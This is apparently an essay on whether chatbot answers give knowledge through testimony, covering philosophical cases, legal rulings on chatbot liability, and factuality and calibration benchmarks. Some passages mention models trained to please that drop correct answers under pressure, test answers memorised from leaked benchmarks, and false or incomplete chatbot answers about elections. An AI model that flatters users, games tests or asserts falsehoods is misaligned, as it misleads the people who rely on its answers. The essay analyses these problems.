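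Carter and Nickel answer Faulkner with a case in which nobody in the chain believes the result. Three religious physicists expect to show that a certain particle does not appear, because its existence would contradict their faith. One of them observes it and submits a paper to *Nature*. The other two review the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. Stella then teaches the result in a physics class. None of the four believes that the particle exists, but her students seem to learn that it does. The case is strained, because it is hard to imagine physicists confirming an observation so carefully without believing it. But it shows why belief seems unnecessary, since the measurements, the review and the repeated experiment connect Stella's statement to the particle whatever the four believe.

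Stella understands what she teaches, but Carter and Nickel describe a speaker who doesn't. Rupert has laryngitis and can't get his laptop online, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider. Ian repeats the instructions to his father without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the connection. Defenders of the principle can say that Ian gives hearsay instead of testimony, since he works more like an answering machine than a witness. Hearsay may be the right name for it, but Rupert still finds out what to do.

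### The talking clock

Freschi suspects that classical Indian philosophers would have treated an ordinary clock, which understands nothing, as a sign. On this reading, we see where the hour hand is and infer that it is eight. Matthew Dasti holds instead that clocks and similar devices are cases of linguistic communication, though he has accepted that this view may partly depart from Nyāya.

A clock that plays the words "It is 8 o'clock" is harder to classify as a mere sign. Freschi compares it with C. A. J. Coady's example of a call-centre worker, unknown to the customer, who tells him how much he owes for his phone. She is only reading the number from a screen, as an automatic system could. Freschi asks how the clock is different if the customer gets testimony from her. One difference is that the worker might notice an absurd bill, but when the bill is correct, the customer seems to learn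 the amount equally well from her or from an automatic system.

Dasti's concession is reasonable as far as early Nyāya is concerned, because a clock doesn't want to convey anything. Gaṅgeśa's localism could admit the talking clock easily, but it would also admit a stopped clock that happened to play the right hour. The talking clock is a simpler problem for Faulkner than the physicists are, since nobody has to know that it is eight before the clock announces it. He could reply that the hearer relies on an instrument and not on testimony. (Indian philosophers generally thought that even reading involves inference, from written signs to spoken words, so for them a chatbot's answer on a screen would involve inference, but so would an email from a pharmacist.)

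### Where a model belongs

Critics often say that language models lack beliefs, understand nothing, and are right only by accident. The cases show that these are separate claims.

| Speaker | Believes the statement? | Understands it? | Has a non-accidental link to its truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | No | No | No |
| Mistaken deceiver | No | Yes | No |
| Ian on the phone | No | No | Yes |
| Working talking clock | No | No | Yes |
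| Stella | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these speakers believes the statement, but the hearers of the last three seem to learn something. The cases of Ian and the clock suggest that the speaker doesn't need to understand the statement either. Unlike the parrot's statement, theirs are linked to the truth, because Ian repeats what a competent person told him and the clock's mechanism keeps time.

Whether models have beliefs or understand anything is disputed, but their accuracy can be measured. A parrot that picked dates at random would get about one birthday in 365 right. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions about drug interactions correctly can't be doing so by chance. On such questions it belongs with Ian and the clock, or with Stella if it understands the pharmacology. But the link may be missing on other questions. If the same model gives a plausible date for somebody whose birthday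 it never learned, and the date happens to be right, the user is just lucky, like someone who hears the parrot name the right date. A high average score can include some of these lucky answers.

Understanding may still matter because it helps speakers catch mistakes. Stella would notice if her notes said that *Homo erectus* evolved from modern humans, but Ian could swap two steps of the instructions without realising it. A model that lacked understanding might similarly explain the ibuprofen interaction correctly and then recommend the wrong timing. A critic who thinks that models understand nothing therefore has a reason to expect such errors, but would have to find them in a model's answers to show that it is unreliable.

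Audi's worry about Stella also applies to models. Developers can train a model to give the answers that raters prefer, just as a school can tell Stella what to teach. If raters could easily have preferred a false answer about ibuprofen, the model's true answer isn't safe, because the model could easily have given the false one instead. The true answer is much safer if pharmacists checked the answers against good evidence, even if the model would have learned a falsehood from worse raters.

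The theories disagree about what the man gains from the true sentence about ibuprofen. On the early Nyāya view, a model that knows nothing and wants to convey nothing can't give him knowledge through testimony, however accurate it is, though he could still infer from its record that the sentence is probably true. On Gaṅgeśa's localism, he gains knowledge as long as he takes the sentence to be fit and has no defeater. He would gain it equally from a birthday the model guessed correctly, so the theory is useless for deciding which answers to rely on. On Phillips's account of knowledge, the process that produced the sentence matters, so accuracy counts only when it results from a good process.

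Faulkner and Lackey would both say the man can learn from a model that repeats what cardiologists discovered, provided its output counts as testimony. They would disagree if the model correctly worked out an interaction that nobody had studied. If the model knows nothing, nobody in the chain knew about the interaction, so on Faulkner's view the man can't get testimonial knowledge of it. Lackey requires only that the statement is reliable and that the man has some positive reason to trust it. Her view fits this case better, because a sound method can connect the answer to the facts even if nobody knew them before.

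## Is a model's output an assertion, an instrument reading or something else?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a chatbot's sentence about ibuprofen is an assertion, an instrument reading or something else. The answer could affect which reasons should lead the man with the sore knee to believe the sentence, whom he can blame if it is false, and whether he may trust it by default, as Reid and Burge think hearers may trust other people.

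### The case for and against assertion

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, developers tune models to be informative, and people keep using them because they often are. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Researchers who complain about hallucinations rely on the difference between stating facts and telling stories, since a false statement is not a fault in a story the user asked for. Third, much like people who have asserted something, chatbots defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting them, and retract them when someone shows they are unsupported.

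Most theories of assertion also require the speaker to understand the sentence and be capable of believing it. In H. P. Grice's 1957 account, she must also intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. A pharmacist does all this without noticing, but it is doubtful that a chatbot does.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, object on the grounds that assertion is a social practice. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. Models that have only been pretrained fail the first requirement, while models tuned for correctness may meet it but fail the second. According to Williams and Bayne's summary, people can sanction a speaker only if they track her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing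 credibility is bad for her. Users can track a chatbot's credibility, and human feedback during training may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility can't be bad for them.

They illustrate this with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors. It responds to a loss of credibility, but its readings still don't seem to be assertions. Schlangen (2025) similarly holds that something isn't a commitment unless breaking it can have consequences. This may not matter to a hearer who only wants accurate readings, since recalibration improves them even though the thermometer has no interests. It matters if he also wants someone to hold responsible for errors.

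Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Passengers seem to learn from both in the same way. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) argues that present-day models can't make assertions because they can't cooperate. In the ideal case, a speaker takes her hearer's goal into account and tries to get things right for him, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. A hearer who receives this respect owes it in return. Since we don't owe it to present-day models, Almotahari concludes that they don't have it for us and so can't cooperate.

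This argument relies heavily on the ideal case. A sullen clerk who reads out a gate number may not care whether anyone catches their flight, but passengers still learn where to go. Almotahari can reply that the clerk is at least able to cooperate, but it is hard to see how the passengers' knowledge could depend on an ability the clerk isn't using.

Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler asked what she did today might answer "zoo!" She only partly understands the word and has no reputation to protect, but she is doing something similar to an older child who says, "We went to the zoo." Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. They argue that chatbots partly understand many concepts and have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that acts such as asserting and betting don't come in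 degrees. The toddler example weakens their objection, because children don't seem to begin asserting things on any particular day. But calling "zoo!" a proto-assertion doesn't establish whether the toddler went to the zoo.

### No speaker, no testimony

In the LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT takes a stricter view. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and others can question them and see how their thinking develops. TsviBT writes that a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The essay mainly criticises people who publish LLM-generated text as their own.

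In one of its examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has one witness instead of two, and he can find this out by asking them. If the man reads on three websites that ibuprofen is harmless with aspirin, and the same chatbot wrote all three pages, he too has only one source, but unlike David, he has no author who can tell him so.

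Critics replied in the comments that we can question a model more easily than a book or a dead author, and that recent models are more reliable than most people. The man can keep asking the model about ibuprofen, but if it answers from its weights alone, its explanations may not show where the original sentence came from. The point about reliability matters more to a hearer who only wants the truth, though there may still be nobody who takes responsibility for what a reliable source says.

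Another commenter pointed out that a person and a model often write text together. TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens as the person does more of the work. If a cardiologist checks a model's paragraph, corrects it and publishes it under her own name, readers have her testimony, and they can consider what she knows and blame her if she was careless.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Chatbots adapt to what users write, but they don't change course by reflecting on their norms. This weakens the argument from retraction. A pharmacist with good reasons for her answer should keep to it when a customer wrongly objects, but a model trained to please may abandon a correct answer under the same pressure. A retraction therefore counts in a speaker's favour only if the challenge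 was good.

### Reading a chatbot like a thermometer

If nobody is speaking, the man could treat the chatbot as an instrument. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) describes Ernest Sosa's conditions for justified belief from instruments. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user needs a good reason to assume so, such as having seen it work repeatedly or heard from others that it does. Trusting it by default therefore isn't justified. If the reading is wrong, the user can blame the manufacturer or himself, but not the instrument.

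Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so Sosa's conditions would leave us with no justified beliefs from instruments. Iizuka answers that someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about 1:55, so a small error does no harm. This reply is convincing for clocks but helps less with chatbots. A chatbot can get a dose wrong by a factor of ten, and its claim that two drugs interact is either true or false, not slightly inaccurate. A thermometer also measures only one quantity, so its owner can learn a great deal from a few checks, whereas a chatbot can be reliable about common painkillers and unreliable about birthdays.

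Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs by how the hearer treats the output. A hearer who takes it at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who interprets it regards the source as an instrument. People can treat each other in either way. If a friend who is always late says she is five minutes away and you conclude that she will arrive in fifteen, you are treating her as an instrument.

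Filtering can also make an unreliable source useful. Suppose that a chatbot's statements are true with probability a, and that the hearer can tell whether a statement is true with probability b. He believes the statements that seem true to him and ignores the rest. The probability that a statement he believes is true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, this comes to about 0.93. But the result depends heavily on b. If the man's judgements are no better than coin tosses, b is 0.5 and the result is 0.6, the same as if he believed everything. If false answers sound more convincing to him than true ones, so that b is 0.4, the result falls to 0.5. Iizuka admits that we don't know whether people can recognise the signs of a machine's errors, especially if they unconsciously treat it as a person.

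A philosopher can also apply theories of testimony to machines without claiming that machines really testify. Billy Wheeler argues that some machines are testifiers, because they can deceive people or withhold information. Iizuka doubts that chatbots can do this but thinks it reasonable to treat certain machines as "quasi-testifiers". Lackey's theory is easier to apply to quasi-testifiers than Burge's, because it doesn't require the source to be rational.

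### A third kind of source

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that neither category fits. Theories of instruments deal with signs and indicators, and neglect the sentences that users of a chatbot come to believe. Theories of testimony usually assume that a testifier has intentions, that others can hold her responsible, and that she can betray people who trust her. A collapsing bridge lets people down, but only its builders could betray them. Freiman had earlier proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, and now adds the concept of AI-testimony, which has three conditions:

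1. The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
2. An AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other person directly involved.
3. The hearer experiences it much as he would experience the same testimony from a person.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions and a phone that reads out a text message from the user's brother. It includes a virtual assistant that uses official data to report that 2,414,347,324 doses of COVID-19 vaccine have been given, because nobody thought of that particular sentence.

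According to Freiman's definition, a hearer gains knowledge when these conditions hold and the proposition is true. This is too generous because it doesn't require any connection between the output and the facts. A chatbot's lucky guess at a birthday would give its user knowledge, as the parrot's lucky sentence does in Gaṅgeśa's theory. The third condition also has little to do with warrant. The vaccination figure is just as well supported in a spreadsheet as in a friendly voice, though people may believe the voice more readily.

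Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for its false answers. There may be many of them, including those who chose the data, trained the model and built the product, and Freiman leaves open how to divide the blame.

### Moves in a game

A more radical objection is that a chatbot's sentences don't mean anything. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023, *Ergo*) presents three arguments for this view. The first is that words refer to things only if the speaker has the right causal or social connection to them, which chatbots lack. The second is that meaning requires an intention to communicate, which chatbots also lack. The third is that speakers must follow conventions, which they can do only if they could have done otherwise. Drivers follow a convention when they keep to one side of the road, because they could agree to use the other, but a heart has no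 alternative to pumping blood, and on this argument a chatbot has no alternative either.

Mallory accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but argues that users need not be deluded, because they are engaging in make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. The outputs can play this role without being meaningful, just as an actor can stab Caesar with a banana even though the farmer never intended it as a dagger. Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If you hear that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is.

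You learn this because Italy really has that shape. Similarly, make-believe with a chatbot can inform the man about ibuprofen only if the chatbot's sentences tend to match the facts. Mallory leaves the full account of chatbots' reliability to other work. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory also recognises no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, because on this view the chatbot is just a better prop.

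The arguments for meaninglessness are also open to question. A sentence in a grammar book keeps its ordinary meaning even if nobody uses it to communicate. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* cites Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that the history of a model's words can be enough for them to refer to things. The model's "ibuprofen" comes from texts by people who used the word for the drug. If that history is enough, the man can take the sentence literally and ask whether it is true.

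Ruyant supports a similar view in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, because norms of use determine what it represents. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define. Most of its outputs are fictional examples of such texts, but they can become real emails or news reports when people adopt them.

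A text about painkillers can be appropriate without being true, so if Ruyant is right, the man needs reasons from outside the fiction to believe it. If a clinic copies the chatbot's sentence into a leaflet, he can also blame the clinic for any mistake. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* responds that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. When the clinic adopts the words, its pharmacists can check them against the evidence.

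### What a model inherits from human testimony

The same paper distinguishes two ways facts can constrain an answer. The first is derivative answerability, in which a model may inherit the effects of past corrections because the people who wrote its training text had measured things and found one another's mistakes. The second is live answerability, which requires that a new discrepancy can affect the answer now, for example through a search or a measurement. Suppose a laboratory reports 3.2 mg of lead in a sample. If its instrument has drifted, a calibration check can reveal the error. A model that produces the same figure because such numbers are common in laboratory reports has no such check, even if the figure happens to be right.

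Inherited corrections help only if they were meant to make the text more accurate. A model trained on propaganda may inherit corrections that brought the text closer to the party line. The paper also predicts that models preserve general patterns better than exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. The man could therefore reasonably trust the chatbot's account of how ibuprofen interferes with aspirin more than the title of a study it cites. For an interaction discovered last month, he would need an answer that draws on a current source. Neither kind of answerability makes the model responsible for a mistake, so the man would still have to hold someone else responsible.

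### When the dispute is only about a word

Some of these disagreements make no difference to the hearer. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who learns that nobody is speaking can still believe the announcements on the same basis as before. Freiman wants a new name for machine speech but could agree with Fricker about the passenger. Almotahari acknowledges that the use of "assertion" is partly a matter of terminology. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that such disputes conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency.

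A simple test is to ask whether two positions give the hearer different reasons, different people to blame or a different default.

| Position | Which reasons count? | Whom can the hearer blame? | Can he trust by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assertion | The model's competence and sincerity | The model, and perhaps its makers | Yes, if anti-reductionism extends to models |
| Proto-assertion | The same, allowing for missing abilities | Mainly people, though users may correct the model | Unclear |
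| No speaker | Evidence from the original sources or a person who checked the text | Whoever published it | No |
| Instrument reading | A record on similar questions | The maker, or a careless user | No |
| AI-testimony | Evidence about the system and about what it says | The people and institutions behind it | Freiman's conditions don't settle this |
| Make-believe | Evidence that the game matches the facts | Whoever presents the output as fact | No |
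| Derived from human testimony | How well past corrections survive, and what can correct the answer now | The people who supply or use the system | No |

The choice between these labels matters little to a hearer who already has good evidence of a chatbot's accuracy. A record of accurate answers about drug interactions supports the man's belief equally well whether he calls the output an instrument reading or AI-testimony. The choice matters more if he has no such evidence, because only a few of these positions might still allow him to trust the answer. It also matters if he wants someone to take responsibility for the answer, as a speaker does on Moran's assurance view.

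### Who answers for the sentence?

Philip Nickel suggests that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, because no person decides what the chatbot will say. The comparison works better when an organisation endorses the outputs in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines.

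In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what the chatbot on its website told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. A page linked from the answer said otherwise, and the airline refused a refund. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part was less accurate than another.

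The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is sound. A customer who asks an airline about its fares is entitled to hold the airline to the answer, however the airline produces it.

When the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, holding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and he soon established that the accusation was false. The court also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor recoverable damages.

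Moffatt relied on the answer without a clear reason to doubt it, while Riehl had several reasons for doubt. The Georgia court's question about the reasonable reader resembles Iizuka's question about whether a hearer takes an output at face value. The court's answer therefore doesn't mean that a disclaimer protects a company whatever its chatbot says.

Later in 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely stated that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated xAI as responsible for the statement even though no employee had written it.

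A company that takes responsibility for its chatbot's answers can supply some of the assurance that the chatbot lacks. If the company has to pay when an answer is false, it also has a reason to check the answers, which gives hearers some evidence that they are accurate. This works especially well for promises about the company's own conduct. Air Canada could have honoured its chatbot's answer by granting the refund, but if a chatbot wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe, its developer cannot make the drug safe.

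The company can use a disclaimer to withdraw this assurance without making the answers less accurate. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is also a weak defeater, because it gives no error rate for any particular kind of question. If the man already knows that chatbots make mistakes, he learns little from it except that the company may not accept the blame. A warning that the chatbot often confuses doses would give him a much better reason to check its answers about them.

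Legal responsibility gives less protection when mistakes are hard to detect. Moffatt could show exactly how much the wrong answer had cost him. If a chatbot wrongly told the man that he could take the two drugs together at any time, and he later had a heart attack, he would struggle to prove that the answer caused it. The developer would therefore have less reason to fear a lawsuit over this mistake than over a wrong fare.

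*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a safeguard that wouldn't depend on proving harm afterwards. If a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary is seriously corrupt, even a reliable chatbot should answer yes or no only if it has a certificate of entitlement that auditors can check and the public can contest. Applied to medicine, this would let the man or his pharmacist examine the grounds for an answer before he takes the tablets. It would also be stricter than what most people require of a pharmacist, who rarely has to document her grounds for each piece of advice.

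## How can a model's competence and calibration be tested?

The man with the sore knee has looked up a dozen of his chatbot's answers about drugs and found them all correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot that got 22% of such questions wrong would still answer twelve in a row correctly about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, he would have to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes. Hardly anyone would check that many, so he has to rely on researchers who put thousands of questions to many models. They test competence, which is how reliably a model gets a given kind of question right, and calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are true.

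### How researchers build a factual test

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with known answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have one short answer. Short answers are easy to grade, but a chatbot's reply about ibuprofen may contain dozens of claims. The paper leaves open whether models that do well on short answers are also accurate in long ones.

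*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tries to repair other problems with SimpleQA. The original benchmark contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, a third of its questions asked for a date, and some of its reference answers were wrong. The repaired version has 1,000 questions. Some repairs changed the scores by changing only what counted as correct. When the researchers accepted a range of values for numerical answers, such as any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

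Benchmark builders also make their tests hard on purpose, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all got wrong, and finally removed those that all the leading models could answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on their test in September 2025, at 55.6, but this doesn't mean that it was wrong about nearly half of what people asked it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that starts with questions of interest to many users but keeps only those that models still found challenging. The man wants to know how often a chatbot is wrong about ordinary questions, and tests like these tend to exaggerate it.

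The most informative current benchmark for this purpose is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A language model, GPT-5, wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so GPT-5 changed it to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Using GPT-5 made the test easier to extend, but the team acknowledges that the wording may favor models from the same family. The questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

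### Right, wrong and declined

Models take the AA-Omniscience test without a search engine and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. One example question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, that counts as abstaining.

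Another language model grades the replies, and some are hard to classify. To find these, Haas and colleagues had a grading model grade each reply to SimpleQA Verified ten times and looked for replies that received different grades. One said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, but the reference answer was 200. Another said that a television series never gives the exact number of years a character worked in his department, but the reference answer was seven. This second reply could count as a wrong answer or as a polite way of declining to answer.

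Jackson and colleagues combine the grades into a net score,

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 had tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but it answered wrongly 81% of the time when it didn't get a question right.

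Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results on a harder version of the test, released in October 2026, that removes questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest share of correct answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

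If Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and its net score is 67, then it answered about 12% incorrectly and declined or gave partial answers to the remaining 9%. So when it commits to an answer, it is wrong about 13% of the time (12 out of 91), and this figure matters more to a hearer than the other two. Only an expert could be expected to answer these questions, and the model's error rate on common painkillers is probably much lower.

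Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it answered partially or declined. This is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are false. For Fable 5.2 the rate is about 57% (12 out of 21). If the model learned the other nine answers and made no new mistakes, it would be right 88% of the time, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because every question it still failed to get right would be one it answered wrongly. The firm's overall index of model ability gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations a weight of 5%, according to its account of its methods. With those weights, the nine extra correct answers would raise the model's index score by about one point through accuracy and lower it by about two through the hallucination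 rate.

A low hallucination rate is still useful when a model also knows a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. If it got half the questions right, it would answer 4% of the other half wrongly, or 2% of all the questions, and about one in 26 of its answers would be false. If it gets more than about a fifth of the questions right, its answers are more likely to be right than Fable 5.2's. The man might then prefer it, even if it told him more often that it didn't know. But a model can also have a low rate while knowing very little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, because it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

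A score may also reflect more than one model's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, set a record on AA-Omniscience in June 2026, the system had sent 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The score describes the two models together, which is reasonable if users get the same combination but would mislead a company that used only one of them.

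### Competence at what?

Śrīharṣa's question about what a reliable speaker is reliable *about* also applies to reading benchmarks. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science. The man should look at the health results before the overall ranking, and at results on drug interactions if he can find them.

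However, the more closely he matches the subject, the fewer questions he can use. Six thousand questions on 42 topics average about 143 per topic. If a model gets 80% of 143 questions right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of their questions, which leaves about 14 per topic and a margin of about 21 points. They warn readers not to draw conclusions about particular subjects from the public questions alone.

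Test makers may keep some questions private to prevent leaks. If developers train a model on a test's questions and answers, deliberately or because someone has posted them on the web, the model can repeat the answers without being any better at similar questions. Suppose a model would get 60% of new questions right, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%.

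A model that memorised a leaked test answer about aspirin would still be right about aspirin, and the man would lose nothing by believing it. But the leak makes the model's test score weaker evidence of how well it will answer questions outside the test, such as his question about another drug.

One way to detect leaks is to compare scores on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched the new version of AA-Omniscience. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and the average score on the public questions was 0.2 points lower, whereas a leak would have made it higher. This is good evidence that leaks haven't generally distorted the results, although an average over 86 models could hide a leak that helped one of them. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified don't allow this comparison because all their questions are public. In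 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its overall index to discourage developers from gaming it.

### Questions people actually ask

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study that tested seven AI platforms before the US midterm elections, using popular searches copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Since the researchers didn't select questions for difficulty, these figures are a better guide to what a voter would encounter than a score on SimpleQA Verified.

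Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Claude models lead AA-Omniscience, so general knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy about voting. Voting rules vary between states and counties and change between elections, so a model that answers from its weights may give last year's deadline.

Other election tests in 2026 produced figures from zero to 36%, mostly because they counted different things. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. ISD thought the inaccurate or outdated answers, 12% of all the answers, could seriously mislead someone. That share is close to Gardner's 13.9%.

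Someone who counts only false statements will miss omissions. CyberScoop describes a study in which two models' error rates fell to zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. Similarly, if the chatbot tells the man that ibuprofen can weaken aspirin's effect but leaves out the timing, a grader could mark the answer correct even though the man still wouldn't know when to take his tablets.

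The highest figure comes from a study by the company Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). This figure depends heavily on the length of the answers. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false and errors are independent, an answer that makes 15 claims has a 37% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.37). A reader who believes one sentence from that answer is much less likely to believe something false than a reader who believes all of it.

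### Do the cited sources support the claims?

Many chatbots attach links to their answers, which lets readers check the source instead of trusting the model. A link supports an answer only if the page backs up the specific claim. For example, a chatbot might say that ibuprofen causes more heart attacks in people who take aspirin, and cite the FDA's paper on the two drugs. The link would work and the paper would be on the right subject, but its evidence comes from tests on platelets, not from heart attack rates.

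States United's *AI and Elections* refers to a study, commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, which found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, frequently gave answers that the cited sources didn't support. A wrong citation can do more harm than none, since a reader who sees a link to a respectable source may see no need to check it.

Counting citations is much easier than checking them. Gardner's team collected about 1.57 million and found that 17% led to local and regional news outlets, 10.8% to national news and 4.6% to campaign websites. These figures show which publishers the platforms rely on, but not whether the pages agree with the answers. The team also found that when the platforms answered in Spanish and cited an official source, only 15% of the links led to a page in Spanish, so most of these links would be of little use to a voter who reads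 only Spanish, even if the citations were correct.

Even careful benchmarks may leave citations unchecked. In AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis uses to test models on long office projects, the graders see the finished document but not the sources it cites. They are told to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". A model could therefore score well with neat citations to pages that don't support its claims. The firm's version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey is stricter. Its graders compare each document with the source files, and a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A high score on a test like this should make a reader more willing to trust the model's citations without opening them.

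A cited page can also support the claim and still be wrong. With voting rules, this is often because the page is out of date. A full test of citations therefore has to cover whether the page exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it is a good source. The man can check the first two himself in a minute. For the third, he again has to decide whom to believe, but he is now judging a page with a named publisher rather than a model.

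### Measuring calibration

Unless a model is perfectly accurate, it helps to know which of its answers are doubtful. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

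calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about drugs. It states 90% confidence in 50 of them and gets 40 right. It states 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 30 right. Its accuracy in the first group is 80%, which differs from its stated confidence by 0.1. Its accuracy in the second is 60%, so there is no gap. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

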